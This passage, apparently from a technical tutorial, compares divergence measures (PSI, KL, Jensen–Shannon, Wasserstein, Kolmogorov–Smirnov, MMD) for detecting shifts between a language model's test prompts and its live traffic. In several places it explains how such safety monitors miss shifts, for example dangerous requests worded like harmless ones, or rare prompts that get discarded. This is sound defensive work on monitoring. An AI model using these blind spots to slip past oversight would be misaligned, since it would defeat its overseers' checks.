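P(vanished) is the share of the tests whose outcomes no longer occur in deployment, and Q(new) is the share of deployment whose outcomes were missing from the tests. The constant f*(0) is the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. It is ½ for total variation and ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 for Jensen–Shannon. It is infinite for KL(Q‖P), chi-square and PSI, so one new prompt in a million makes these measures infinite. It is zero for KL(P‖Q), but KL(P‖Q) and PSI both become infinite when a tested category disappears from deployment. A safety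 team can easily encounter such a disappearance, because its test suite may contain kinds of attack that do not appear in a week's sample of traffic.

Suppose none of a developer's 1,000 test prompts asks for legal advice, but such requests then make up 5% of traffic while everything else shrinks in proportion. Total variation is 0.05 and Jensen–Shannon is 0.018, but PSI is infinite because the legal category is empty in the test set. Ba cites a 2023 critique by Tom that describes two usual remedies, dropping the infinite term or merging bins until none is empty. Another is to add a pseudocount, a small made-up count that gives the empty category a minimum share. The resulting PSI depends heavily on the remedy chosen.

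| Treatment of the empty category | PSI |
|---|---|
| Drop the infinite term | 0.003 |
| Merge it with a category that had 30% of the tests | 0.006 |
| Merge it with a category that had 5% of the tests | 0.03 |
| Assume a test share of 1 in 1,000 | 0.19 |
| Assume a test share of 1 in 10,000 | 0.31 |
| Assume a test share of 1 in a million | 0.54 |

On the same data, the largest value is about 200 times the smallest. A monitor with the common alarm threshold of 0.2 would raise an alarm if the minimum share were 1 in 10,000, but not if it were 1 in 1,000. Chi-square is even more sensitive because its term for the new category is roughly q²/p, which grows tenfold when the assumed share p is cut by a factor of ten.

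None of the existing 1,000 test prompts asks for legal advice, so the true share of such requests could be anything up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level, and PSI could be anywhere from 0.13 to infinity. No formula can recover the missing information from these prompts, but collecting more would help.

Ba recommends Jensen–Shannon when there are small categories, because it stays finite without replacing zeros. Sudjianto and Burakov prefer PSI for monitoring, because missing a real shift usually does more harm than a false alarm. Their argument is reasonable for well-filled bins, but when a bin is empty, PSI's extra sensitivity comes mostly from the number chosen to replace the zero. It seems better to use a bounded measure for the overall distance and to report new categories separately, with their share of traffic.

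### Small shifts

For small shifts, most f-divergences are multiples of one another. Write the ratio as q/p = 1 + u, where u is the relative change in an outcome's probability. A Taylor expansion of f around 1 gives

f(1 + u) ≈ f(1) + f′(1) u + ½ f″(1) u².

The first term is zero, and the second averages to zero under P because the average ratio is 1. The average of u² under P is χ²(Q‖P), so

D_f(Q‖P) ≈ ½ f″(1) χ²(Q‖P).

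*On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (2013) derives this as the second-order case of a longer series. For KL, f(t) = t ln t, so f″(1) = 1 and the multiple is ½. The multiple is also ½ for KL in the other direction, so PSI, the sum of the two, is approximately χ². For Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger the multiple is 1/8, and the Rényi divergence of order α is about α/2 times chi-square.

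Ba gives the example of a language model that sorts a bank's prompts into five categories. The reference shares are 25%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 15%, and one week's shares are 40%, 25%, 17%, 11% and 7%. The table compares the approximation with the exact value for that shift and for a second shift, in which a single category grows from 0.01% to 1%.

| Measure | Multiple of χ² | Bank: approximate | Bank: exact | Rare category: approximate | Rare category: exact |
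|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 1 | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.98 | 0.046 |
| KL(Q‖P) | ½ | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.49 | 0.036 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/8 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1 | 0.190 | 0.174 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The approximation is never off by more than about 10%, even though the bank's largest category grows by 15 percentage points. For this shift, PSI, KL and Jensen–Shannon are almost constant multiples of one another. Ba chose the order-2 Rényi divergence for this example because it gives large ratios more weight, and compared its value of 0.174 with a KL divergence of 0.028, but the KL divergence for these shares is 0.097. Most of the remaining difference arises because the order-2 Rényi divergence is about twice the KL divergence for small shifts, so it is not evidence of greater sensitivity.

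The approximation fails badly for the rare category because it requires every ratio to be close to 1, and this category is now 100 times as common as before, even though only 1% of the probability has moved. *On f-divergences between Cauchy distributions* (2021) notes that even the full series can diverge when the ratio has no upper limit, as it does for some pairs of normal distributions.

The choice of measure therefore matters mainly for large shifts and rare categories, and Ba's simulations are consistent with this. With five categories and 1,000 cases in each sample, tests based on KL and on order-2 Rényi both detected an evenly spread shift about 68% of the time. When a shift with the same divergence of 0.02 was concentrated on a category with 5% of the reference data, the KL test detected it 16% of the time and the Rényi test 31%. Ba elsewhere recommends order ½ for shifts in rare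 categories, which contradicts this result. Order 2 is the better choice by the formula if the rare category is growing, because the category's term is q²/p, which increases with the square of its new share q, while at order ½ the term is only √(qp).

Total variation grows in direct proportion to a small shift, whereas the smooth measures grow with its square. The square rule doesn't apply because total variation's f has a corner at t = 1, where the slope jumps from −½ to ½, so it has no second derivative there. If the share of prompts with documents rises from 10% to 11.5% instead of to 13%, total variation halves, from 0.03 to 0.015, but chi-square falls by three quarters, from 0.01 to 0.0025.

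Total variation also ignores how common a category was to begin with. An increase of one percentage point counts the same whether a category goes from 50% to 51% or from 1% to 2%, whereas chi-square is about 25 times as large in the second case.

### Estimating the ratios from samples

All these formulas use the true probabilities, which a developer has to estimate, usually by sorting both samples into bins and using the observed shares. Coarse bins lead to underestimates, by the data-processing inequality, while sampling noise leads to overestimates. With k bins and samples of n and m cases, the average PSI when nothing has changed is about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m), which follows from a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo that Ba cites. With 100 equally common categories and 1,000 prompts in each sample, that is 0.198, almost at the common alarm level. Total variation would average about 0.18 in the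 same case. Ten times as much data would cut the average PSI to 0.02, but total variation only to about 0.06.

Binning fails when there are many features. Ten features with five bins each make 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. Almost every combination would be empty in a sample of 10,000 prompts, and most of the others would contain a single prompt. Clustering keeps the number of bins manageable but hides any change within a cluster.

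PSI also depends on where the bin edges are. Ba repeats Yurdakul and Naranjo's warning that PSI is not truly symmetric when the edges are percentiles of the reference data. Swapping the two samples then moves the edges and changes the result.

Nearest-neighbour methods do without bins. For each deployment prompt i, let ρ_i be the distance in the embedding space to the closest other deployment prompt, and ν_i the distance to the closest reference prompt. If ν_i is much larger than ρ_i, the prompt is in a region that is crowded in deployment and sparse in the tests. With m deployment prompts, n reference prompts and d dimensions, a standard estimate is

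KL(Q‖P) ≈ (d/m) Σ ln(ν_i/ρ_i) + ln(n/(m − 1)).

The estimate includes the factor d because the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, but in high dimensions this factor magnifies small errors. If the distance ratios in a 768-dimensional embedding are off by 1%, the estimate changes by 768 × ln 1.01, or about 7.6. Distances to the nearest neighbour and to a typical point also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, which leaves less difference to measure. Repeated prompts can make the estimate infinite, because ρ_i is zero if two users both send "hi".

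A density-ratio model learns q/p directly. One way to build it is to mix equal numbers of reference and deployment prompts and train a classifier to give the probability c(x) that prompt x came from deployment. If those probabilities are accurate, the ratio is

q(x)/p(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

The average logarithm of this ratio over held-out deployment prompts estimates KL(Q‖P). This method works better on high-dimensional data, because the classifier can learn to ignore features that have not changed. The estimate is least reliable where the ratio is large. A classifier output of 0.99 implies a ratio of 99, and 0.999 implies 999, so an error of less than one percentage point in the probability can change the ratio tenfold. In embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, a classifier can often separate the two samples almost perfectly, and nearly all its outputs for deployment prompts are then in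 this range.

Jensen–Shannon is easier to estimate with a classifier. It equals ln 2 minus the lowest log loss (average negative log probability of the right answer) that any classifier could achieve when telling test prompts from deployment prompts in an even mixture. A real classifier can do no better, so apart from sampling error, ln 2 minus its log loss on new prompts is a lower bound on the divergence. A poor classifier makes the bound too low but can't make a small divergence look large.

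No method can reliably measure a very large KL(Q‖P) from a modest sample without further assumptions. Suppose every deployment prompt falls in a region that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under P. KL(Q‖P) is then at least ln 1,000, or 6.9. A reference sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none from that region. Such a sample would look the same if the region's probability were 1 in a billion, which would make the divergence at least 20.7.

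### Similar and dissimilar outcomes

An f-divergence depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on how similar the outcomes are. Suppose 5% of the test prompts ask for bread recipes, and in deployment those users ask instead for something the tests did not include. Total variation is 0.05 whether they ask for cake recipes or how to make explosives, and every other f-divergence also has the same value in both cases. The developer has to account for the difference in importance, either by choosing categories that separate harmful requests from harmless ones or by giving some categories their own alarms.

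For the same reason, once the distributions of a numerical feature no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not change an f-divergence. Suppose all test prompts are between 100 and 200 tokens long and all deployment prompts are between 300 and 400. Jensen–Shannon is then at its maximum of ln 2, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite in both directions. If deployment prompts later grow to between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens, none of these values changes. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) uses this argument to show that Jensen–Shannon fails the paper's sensitivity condition for measures of drift in a model's predictions.

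This problem arises immediately with embeddings, because two different prompts almost never have exactly the same one. Two samples of distinct prompts from the same week will therefore usually have no values in common. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon, calculated directly from those samples, would be 1 and ln 2 even with no shift. Binning restores the overlap by treating all the prompts in a bin as identical, but prompts on either side of an edge still count as completely different. If one bin for prompt length ends at 200 tokens, an f-divergence treats prompts of 199 and 201 tokens as no more alike than prompts of 10 and 100,000.

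## Wasserstein distance: how far probability mass must move

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar outcomes are by measuring how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If P is a pile of earth and Q is the shape it should have, the work of moving earth is the amount times the distance, and the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn P into Q. Gaspard Monge posed this problem in 1781, and computer scientists often call the result the earth mover's distance.

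A coupling, or transport plan, is a table γ(x, y) of how much probability to move from x to y. The amounts leaving each x must add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at each y must add up to Q(y). Write d(x, y) for the ground distance, which is the developer's chosen measure of how different two outcomes are. For any order p of at least 1, the Wasserstein distance is

W_p(P, Q) = min over γ of [Σ γ(x, y) d(x, y)^p]^(1/p).

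Suppose half of a developer's test prompts have 100 tokens and half have 200, while half of the deployment prompts have 200 and half have 400. One plan moves the prompts at 100 to 200 and those at 200 to 400, an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 tokens. Another plan leaves the prompts at 200 where they are and moves the others by 300 tokens, which also averages 150. No plan has a lower average, so W_1 is 150. With p = 2, long moves count more. The first plan then gives √25,000, or about 158, and the second gives √45,000, or about 212, so W_2 is about 158.

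### The dual form

We can show that 150 is the minimum without checking every plan. Take any function f whose slope is at most 1, meaning that f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than d(x, y). Under any plan, the average of f changes by Σ γ(x, y)(f(y) − f(x)), which is at most the plan's cost. Every such function therefore gives a lower bound on W_1. The best of these bounds is exact, as Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, recall:

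W_1(P, Q) = max over f of (E_Q[f] − E_P[f]).

In the example, f(x) = x has averages of 150 and 300 tokens, a difference of 150.

Total variation is the largest change in the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, however abruptly the function jumps. W_1 is the largest change in the average of any function whose slope is at most 1, whatever its values. If a model's failure rate changes by at most L per unit of ground distance, the overall failure rate can therefore rise by at most L × W_1. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) similarly assumes a Wasserstein limit on the shift to bound the error rates of a detector of machine-written text.

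### The formula for one feature

For a single numerical feature, W_1 is the area between two cumulative curves. Let F_P(t) and F_Q(t) be the shares of prompts with a value of at most t. If F_P(t) is 75% and F_Q(t) is 50%, then at least a quarter of the probability has to cross t from left to right. Adding up what crosses each point gives

W_1(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt.

The plan that moves the mass the least total distance matches test prompts to deployment prompts in order of length, starting with the shortest in each sample. If the samples are the same size, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between matched prompts. For example, test prompts of 50, 100, 150 and 300 tokens and deployment prompts of 80, 100, 400 and 900 tokens have gaps of 30, 0, 250 and 600 tokens, which average 220. The area between the two cumulative distribution functions is also 220.

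| Length in tokens | F_P | F_Q | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 80 | 25% | 0% | 7.5 |
| 80 to 150 | same as F_Q | same as F_P | 0 |
| 150 to 300 | 75% | 50% | 37.5 |
| 300 to 400 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 400 to 900 | 100% | 75% | 125 |
| Total | | | 220 |

### Contrast with f-divergences

Unlike an f-divergence, W_1 keeps growing as two distributions that don't overlap move further apart. If test prompt lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 200 tokens, W_1 is 200 tokens when deployment prompt lengths are spread evenly between 300 and 400 tokens, and 34,850 tokens when they are spread evenly between 30,000 and 40,000.

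W_1 also stays finite when deployment includes categories missing from the tests. In the earlier example of untested requests for legal advice, W_1 is their 5% share times the average distance from the legal prompts to the kinds of prompt they replaced.

W_1's weakness is that it barely changes when probability moves between nearby points. If 5% of prompts go from 199 tokens to 201, W_1 is 0.1 tokens. A developer would want that for length, but in an embedding a dangerous question can be very close to a harmless one. Suppose 1% of prompts change from chemistry homework to similarly worded questions about making a nerve agent, and the two kinds are 0.1 apart on a scale where unrelated prompts are 1 apart. W_1 is then only 0.001, the same as if 0.1% of prompts had moved to an unrelated but harmless topic.

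### What the ground distance does

The choice of ground distance can reverse which of two shifts looks larger. Suppose a developer records each prompt's length and the number of turns in its conversation, and uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance. One shift lengthens every prompt by 200 tokens, and another adds two turns to every conversation. W_1 is 200 for the first shift and 2 for the second if length is measured in tokens, but 0.2 and 2 if it is measured in thousands of tokens. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the reference data removes the units, but it treats a change of one standard deviation as equally important in every feature.

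Embeddings raise the same problem. Euclidean distance depends on a vector's length and direction, but cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, depends only on direction. A move from (1, 0) to (3, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 2 and a cosine distance of 0. A move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has a Euclidean distance of 1.41 and a cosine distance of 1, so the first move is longer in Euclidean distance and the second is longer in cosine distance. If all the vectors have length 1, both distances rank pairs of prompts in the same order.

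Changing the embedding model changes every distance. Kornhardt and colleagues used a Wasserstein distance to rank eight text generators and compared the ranking with people's judgements of which texts were sensible. The rank correlation was 0.79 when the embeddings came from GPT-2 Large and 0.91 when they came from Dream, a newer and larger model.

A ground distance can also measure something that the deployed model ignores. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) studied two traffic-forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, that rescale each stretch of data to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding b vehicles to every reading therefore produces a W_1 of |b| but leaves the forecast errors unchanged. In one road-sensor dataset, W_1 between peak and off-peak hours was 142 vehicles per 15 minutes, yet the average error of Chronos-2 fell by 34% off-peak. W_1 between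 weekdays and weekends was only 55, but the average error rose by 29% at weekends.

When Bishi and colleagues computed W_1 on the rescaled data, larger distances still did not correspond to larger increases in error, probably in part because off-peak traffic is easier to predict anyway.

### Gaussians and the Fréchet distance

W_2 has a closed form when both distributions are Gaussian (normal). With means μ_P and μ_Q and covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q,

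W_2² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For one feature this reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)². If the mean rises from 5 to 5.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.4, W_2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

Researchers who compare image generators fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of each set of images and apply this formula. They call the result the Fréchet distance, and the same method works for text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports both a Gaussian W_2 and a Fréchet distance between the outputs of different language models, and presents the second as a check on the first. For Gaussians the two are the same quantity, apart from whether one takes the square root, so their agreement is not independent evidence. (Both tended to be smaller for the language models whose text a detector handled worst.)

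The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then changes so that half of all prompts have the value −1 and half have +1. The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, so the Fréchet distance is 0, but the true W_2 is 0.64. If the feature measured difficulty, a developer relying on the Fréchet distance would miss a change from questions of mixed difficulty to a split between easy and hard ones.

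The formula also needs a good estimate of each covariance matrix. With 768 features, a covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand prompts. *Detecting the Machine* first reduces the embeddings to 64 dimensions, which leaves 2,080 entries.

### How many prompts an estimate needs

Without the Gaussian assumption, estimating the distance in many dimensions requires very large samples. Weed and Bach show that, for a distribution with a density in d > 2 dimensions, the average W_1 between the distribution and a sample of n cases is roughly proportional to n^(−1/d). The error in the distance between two samples is at most the sum of both samples' errors, so its upper bound shrinks at the same rate, as *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) notes for estimates of this kind.

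Halving the error in d dimensions takes 2^d times as much data, which is about 1,000 times as much in ten dimensions and 10^231 times as much in 768. Going from 1,000 prompts to a million in 768 dimensions would reduce the error by less than 1%.

For example, suppose a monitor uses an embedding with 768 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two random prompts are about 39 apart, and a prompt's nearest neighbor among 1,000 others is still about 36 away. The W_1 between two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution is therefore somewhere between 36 and 39, although the true distance is zero. If every deployment prompt then moves by five standard deviations along one feature, which is a huge shift, the true W_1 is 5, but the value computed from the samples rises by only about 1%.

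Real embeddings are less extreme because their features are correlated. Weed and Bach show that how fast the error shrinks depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of features. If the prompts lie close to a 20-dimensional surface, a thousand times as much data reduces the error by about 29%. The error shrinks faster for tightly clustered data, at first like 1/√n. For 50 clusters, each with a radius of 1% of the largest possible distance, their result gives this faster rate up to 125,000 prompts, but prompts on one topic are usually much more spread out than that.

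### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids computing a distance in high dimensions by projecting all the embeddings onto a random direction, which turns each prompt into one number. It then computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting, repeats this for many directions and averages the results.

In the 768-dimensional example, two samples of 1,000 prompts with no shift have a sliced W_1 of about 0.06. The shift of five standard deviations has a true sliced W_1 of about 0.14, so it now stands out clearly. But the sliced value no longer measures how far the prompts moved, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any one feature. For the same shift, the average shrinks as the number of features grows. A small shift in one feature can therefore be indistinguishable from sampling noise, and with few directions the result also depends on which ones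 are drawn. Searching for the single direction with the largest distance makes narrow shifts easier to detect, but it also picks up chance differences more easily.

Kornhardt and colleagues built their measure, SOL, on slicing. They represent each text by a language model's internal states at every token in the text, instead of by one embedding, and slice twice, first within texts and then across them. SOL detected random tokens at the start of texts, which MAUVE missed. With the internal states already computed, comparing 5,000 texts took about a second. Whatever the dimension, their bound on the sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of texts, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many texts. SOL was 2.1 between two sets of real web text and 22.2 between real text and the output of a standard language model, so even here zero is not the right baseline.

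### Sinkhorn: adding a penalty

Slicing discards the transport plan between whole prompts. A developer who wants the plan, perhaps to see which test prompts correspond to the new traffic, can approximate it instead. Finding the exact plan for two samples of n prompts takes time that grows roughly with n³. Entropic regularization makes the problem easier by adding a penalty that favours spreading each prompt's probability over many destinations. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares human-written and generated biographies in this way, minimizing

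Σ π_ij C_ij + ε Σ π_ij (log π_ij − 1),

where π_ij is the amount moved from text i to text j, C_ij is the squared distance between their embeddings, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this by starting from the matrix with entries exp(−C_ij/ε). It rescales the rows to have the right totals, then the columns, and repeats until both are right.

Regularization speeds up the computation, but the resulting plan spreads probability across more destinations than necessary. If both distributions have half their probability at 0 and half at 1, nothing needs to move, yet with ε = 1 the regularized plan still moves 27% of the probability between the two points. With ε = 0.1, it moves less than 0.01%, but smaller values of ε generally need more iterations.

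The minimum including the penalty is negative in this example (about −2.0 with ε = 1), so it can't serve directly as a squared distance. Researchers often report only the transport cost, or subtract half the regularized cost of transporting each distribution to itself from the minimum. The result of this subtraction, called the Sinkhorn divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical.

Regularization also helps with sample size. *The statistical effect of entropic regularization in optimal transportation* (2020) cites an error bound that shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. But the bound is also proportional to 1/ε raised to a power of about 2 + 5d/4, where d is the dimension, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 4,000 in eight dimensions and by about 2^962 in 768. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but in high dimensions there is no guarantee of an estimate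 that is both accurate and close to the unregularized distance.

### Outliers and partial transport

A few extreme prompts can dominate the Wasserstein distance. If one prompt in 1,000 goes from a short question to a million pasted tokens, W_1 is about 1,000 tokens, the same as if every prompt had grown by 1,000 tokens. W_2 is about 31,600 tokens, while total variation is only 0.001.

Taking the logarithm of the length or capping the ground distance reduces this effect. Partial transport removes it by letting the plan leave a fixed share of each distribution unmoved. With a share of 0.1%, the distance in this example falls back to zero. Unbalanced transport, a related approach, adds a penalty for discarding probability, so the plan discards any probability that would add more than the penalty if moved. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) treats unbalanced transport as one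 of several generalizations of the Wasserstein distance.

Both remedies are risky for safety monitoring because the prompts they discard may be the ones that matter. If 0.5% of users start asking for something far from anything in the tests, and the transport plan is allowed to leave 1% of the mass unmoved, the distance can stay at zero. It seems sensible to have someone read the discarded prompts.

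### Permutation tests

Shuffling the pooled prompts, as in the earlier two-sample test, gives a p-value for any version of the Wasserstein distance. If b of B shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The eight prompt lengths from earlier can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so we can check them all. W_1 is at least 220 in 30 of these splits, the ones that put the 400-token and 900-token prompts in the same group. The p-value is 30/70, or 0.43, so a distance of 220 tokens is no evidence of a shift here.

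Shuffling also accounts for the inflated distances in high dimensions, since they affect the shuffled samples just as much. Weed and Bach prove that the distance from a sample to its distribution stays very close to its average, so a distance only 1% above those between shuffled samples may be statistically significant, even when it is useless as a measure of the shift's size.

The test is valid only if the prompts are interchangeable when there is no shift. Fifty prompts from one conversation don't meet this condition, so the developer should shuffle whole conversations. The embedding must also treat both samples alike. Each shuffle requires a new transport plan, so 1,000 shuffles take a lot of computation with exact transport. Slicing takes much less because it reuses the projections and repeats only the sorting.

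### Use in monitoring

Wasserstein distance is a standard option in monitoring software. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) says that Evidently, a popular drift-detection library, uses either Wasserstein distance or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with Wasserstein recommended for more than 1,000 cases. Dolin and colleagues list it among the tests for clinical models. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practitioners' writing, found it used to track changes in the distribution of labels, but only in the practitioners' writing.

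In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used 137.5 million rows of data that feed the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They gave each row an artificial label and changed the labelling rule partway through, leaving the other features unchanged. They then compared 50 consecutive blocks of data with a reference sample, using a sliced distance with 25 directions over 11 features, and raised an alarm whenever the distance exceeded 0.05.

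When the change flipped 5–10% of all labels, the monitor raised an alarm in 83% of affected blocks and about 10% of unaffected ones. The distance followed the size of the change fairly well (correlation 0.82). When the change flipped only 0.3–0.6% of labels, the monitor raised an alarm in 10–17% of affected blocks, hardly more than in unaffected ones. Pullu and colleagues think random slicing may be part of the reason, but they did not test this.

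The false alarm rate is uncertain because in most scenarios it comes from two or three alarms in 29 unaffected blocks. Nobody had calibrated the threshold of 0.05 on data without a shift, and a permutation test would have been one way to choose a better one. But a permutation test would probably still have flagged one block that stood out in every scenario before the labels changed, because its data differed from the reference sample, apparently due to ordinary daily traffic patterns.

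## Kolmogorov–Smirnov, kernel measures and trained classifiers

The dual form of W_1 searches for the function whose average differs most between test prompts and deployment prompts. Several other distances have the same form. Choose a set F of functions that each turn a prompt into a number, and define

d_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of |E_Q[f] − E_P[f]|.

Statisticians call this an integral probability metric. The set F determines which shifts the metric can detect. If F contains only prompt length, the distance is the change in mean length, and it stays at zero if the prompts switch from English to Spanish but keep the same length.

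| Functions in F | Distance |
|---|---|
| All functions with values between 0 and 1 | Total variation |
| All functions with slope at most 1 | W_1 |
| Steps that are 1 up to some cut-off and 0 after it | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
| Functions of limited size built from a kernel | Maximum mean discrepancy |

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) prove in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that total variation is the only nontrivial f-divergence that is also an integral probability metric.

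A larger set of functions can detect more kinds of shift but is harder to use with samples. The total variation between two samples with no embeddings in common is always 1, because its set includes a function that equals 1 on every sampled deployment prompt and 0 on every sampled test prompt. Limiting the functions' slope, or building them from a kernel, rules out most such functions.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows by construction that no choice of F guarantees that a sample of fixed size will reveal every shift. To apply the construction to prompts, suppose a bot replaces all live traffic with random picks from an archive of a million genuine old prompts. More than 60% of the time, a sample of 1,000 picks contains no repeats and looks exactly like 1,000 genuine prompts.

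### Testing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max over t of |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|.

For the earlier test prompts of 50, 100, 150 and 300 tokens and deployment prompts of 80, 100, 400 and 900 tokens, the largest gap, D, is 0.5 and occurs between 300 and 400 tokens. D depends only on the order of the values, so replacing 900 tokens with a million would leave it at 0.5 but make W_1 enormous.

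With 1,000 prompts in each sample, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about 0.061. This threshold is the same everywhere along the curves, even though chance produces much smaller gaps near the ends than in the middle, so the test is weak in the tails. Suppose 1% of the test prompts and 5% of the deployment prompts are longer than 10,000 tokens, and the rest of the distribution keeps its shape. The largest gap is 0.04, so the test raises no alarm. Yet directly comparing the counts of long prompts, 10 and 50, gives a p-value of less than one in a million.

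The Cramér–von Mises test uses the average squared gap over the pooled data instead of the largest gap. With the same sample sizes, it raises an alarm when the root-mean-square gap exceeds about 0.030, so it can detect a gap of 0.04 that extends over most of the range. It still misses the very long prompts, for which the root-mean-square gap is about 0.023. A variant, the Anderson–Darling test, gives more weight to the tails by dividing each squared gap by H(1 − H), where H is the pooled cumulative share. A developer who already knows that long prompts are risky can monitor their share directly.

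Tests on single features also miss changes in which features occur together. Suppose half of all prompts are in Spanish and half contain a document, both during testing and after release. During testing the two features are independent, so a quarter of prompts are in Spanish and contain a document. After release, every Spanish prompt contains a document and no English prompt does. The total variation distance between the two prompt distributions is 0.5, but each feature on its own has the same distribution as before, so a single-feature test can't detect the change, however much data it uses. If the chatbot fails on 8% of Spanish prompts with documents and never on other prompts, its failure rate rises from 2% to 4%.

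Adding "Spanish with a document" as a feature would solve this, but someone would have to think of it. An embedding with 768 numbers has 294,528 pairs of features, and a shift may involve three or more features at once.

### How maximum mean discrepancy works

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It starts with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two prompts are. The Gaussian kernel is

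k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2γ²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two embeddings and γ is the bandwidth. Identical prompts score 1, and prompts much further apart than γ score almost 0.

Every valid kernel is also a dot product, k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), for some way φ of turning a prompt into a list of numbers. The average of φ(x) over a distribution is its mean embedding, μ_P or μ_Q, and MMD is the distance between the two:

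MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

If φ(x) = x, MMD detects only a change in the mean. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. The Gaussian kernel, for which φ(x) has infinitely many components, is characteristic, meaning that MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical.

Nobody has to compute the infinite list. Multiplying out the square gives

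MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent prompts from P, and y and y′ are independent prompts from Q. In words, this is the average similarity within the tests, plus the average similarity within deployment, minus twice the average similarity between them. The unbiased estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs in the samples. It leaves out the pairing of a prompt with itself, which always scores 1 and would make the result too high.

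For example, a single feature might have test values of 0 and 1 and deployment values of 2 and 3. With γ = 1, the similarity within each sample is 0.607 and the average similarity between the samples is 0.222, so the estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.444 = 0.77. The estimate can also be negative. With test values of 0 and 2 and deployment values of 1 and 3, it is −0.64, because neighbouring values are in different samples.

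A permutation test turns the estimate into a p-value. The four values split into two pairs in only three ways, with estimates of 0.77, −0.12 and −0.64. The observed 0.77 is the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. Real samples allow far more shuffles, and each one takes little computation because it only regroups the same kernel values. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, there are about two million pairs to score.

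Gretton and colleagues also derive conservative thresholds that need no shuffling and hold for any distribution. With 1,000 prompts in each sample and a kernel that never exceeds 1, a version of MMD that includes self-pairs must exceed 0.15 to raise an alarm at the 5% level, although its average without a shift is at most 0.045. For data streams, they propose an estimate that compares each prompt with only two others. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of prompts rather than the square of that number, but the estimate is noisier.

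MMD can also show where the samples differ. The function with the largest difference in averages, known as the witness function, is proportional to

f(t) = E_Q[k(y, t)] − E_P[k(x, t)].

The score is high when a prompt t resembles deployment traffic more than it resembles the tests. A developer can sort last week's prompts by this score and read the ones at the top.

### What the bandwidth controls

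The bandwidth γ sets how far apart two prompts must be to count as different under MMD. The estimate approaches zero both when γ is so small that each prompt is similar only to itself and when γ is so large that all prompts look alike. Gretton and colleagues therefore set γ to the median distance between pairs of prompts in the pooled sample, which they describe as a compromise and a heuristic.

The median can be a poor choice for safety monitoring. In the earlier example, 1% of prompts change from chemistry homework to similarly worded questions about making a nerve agent. The two kinds of prompt are 0.1 apart on a scale where unrelated prompts are 1 apart. When a share s of the prompts moves from a to b, MMD is s√(2 − 2k(a, b)).

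| Shift in 1% of prompts | MMD with γ = 1 | MMD with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Homework to nerve agents, 0.1 apart | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| One unrelated topic to another, 1 apart | 0.009 | 0.014 |

At the median bandwidth, the dangerous change scores about a ninth as high as a harmless change of topic. At the smaller bandwidth, it scores nearly two thirds as high. But with a small bandwidth, most pairs of prompts have a kernel value of almost zero, so the estimate depends on a few close pairs and becomes noisier.

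### Loss of power in high dimensions

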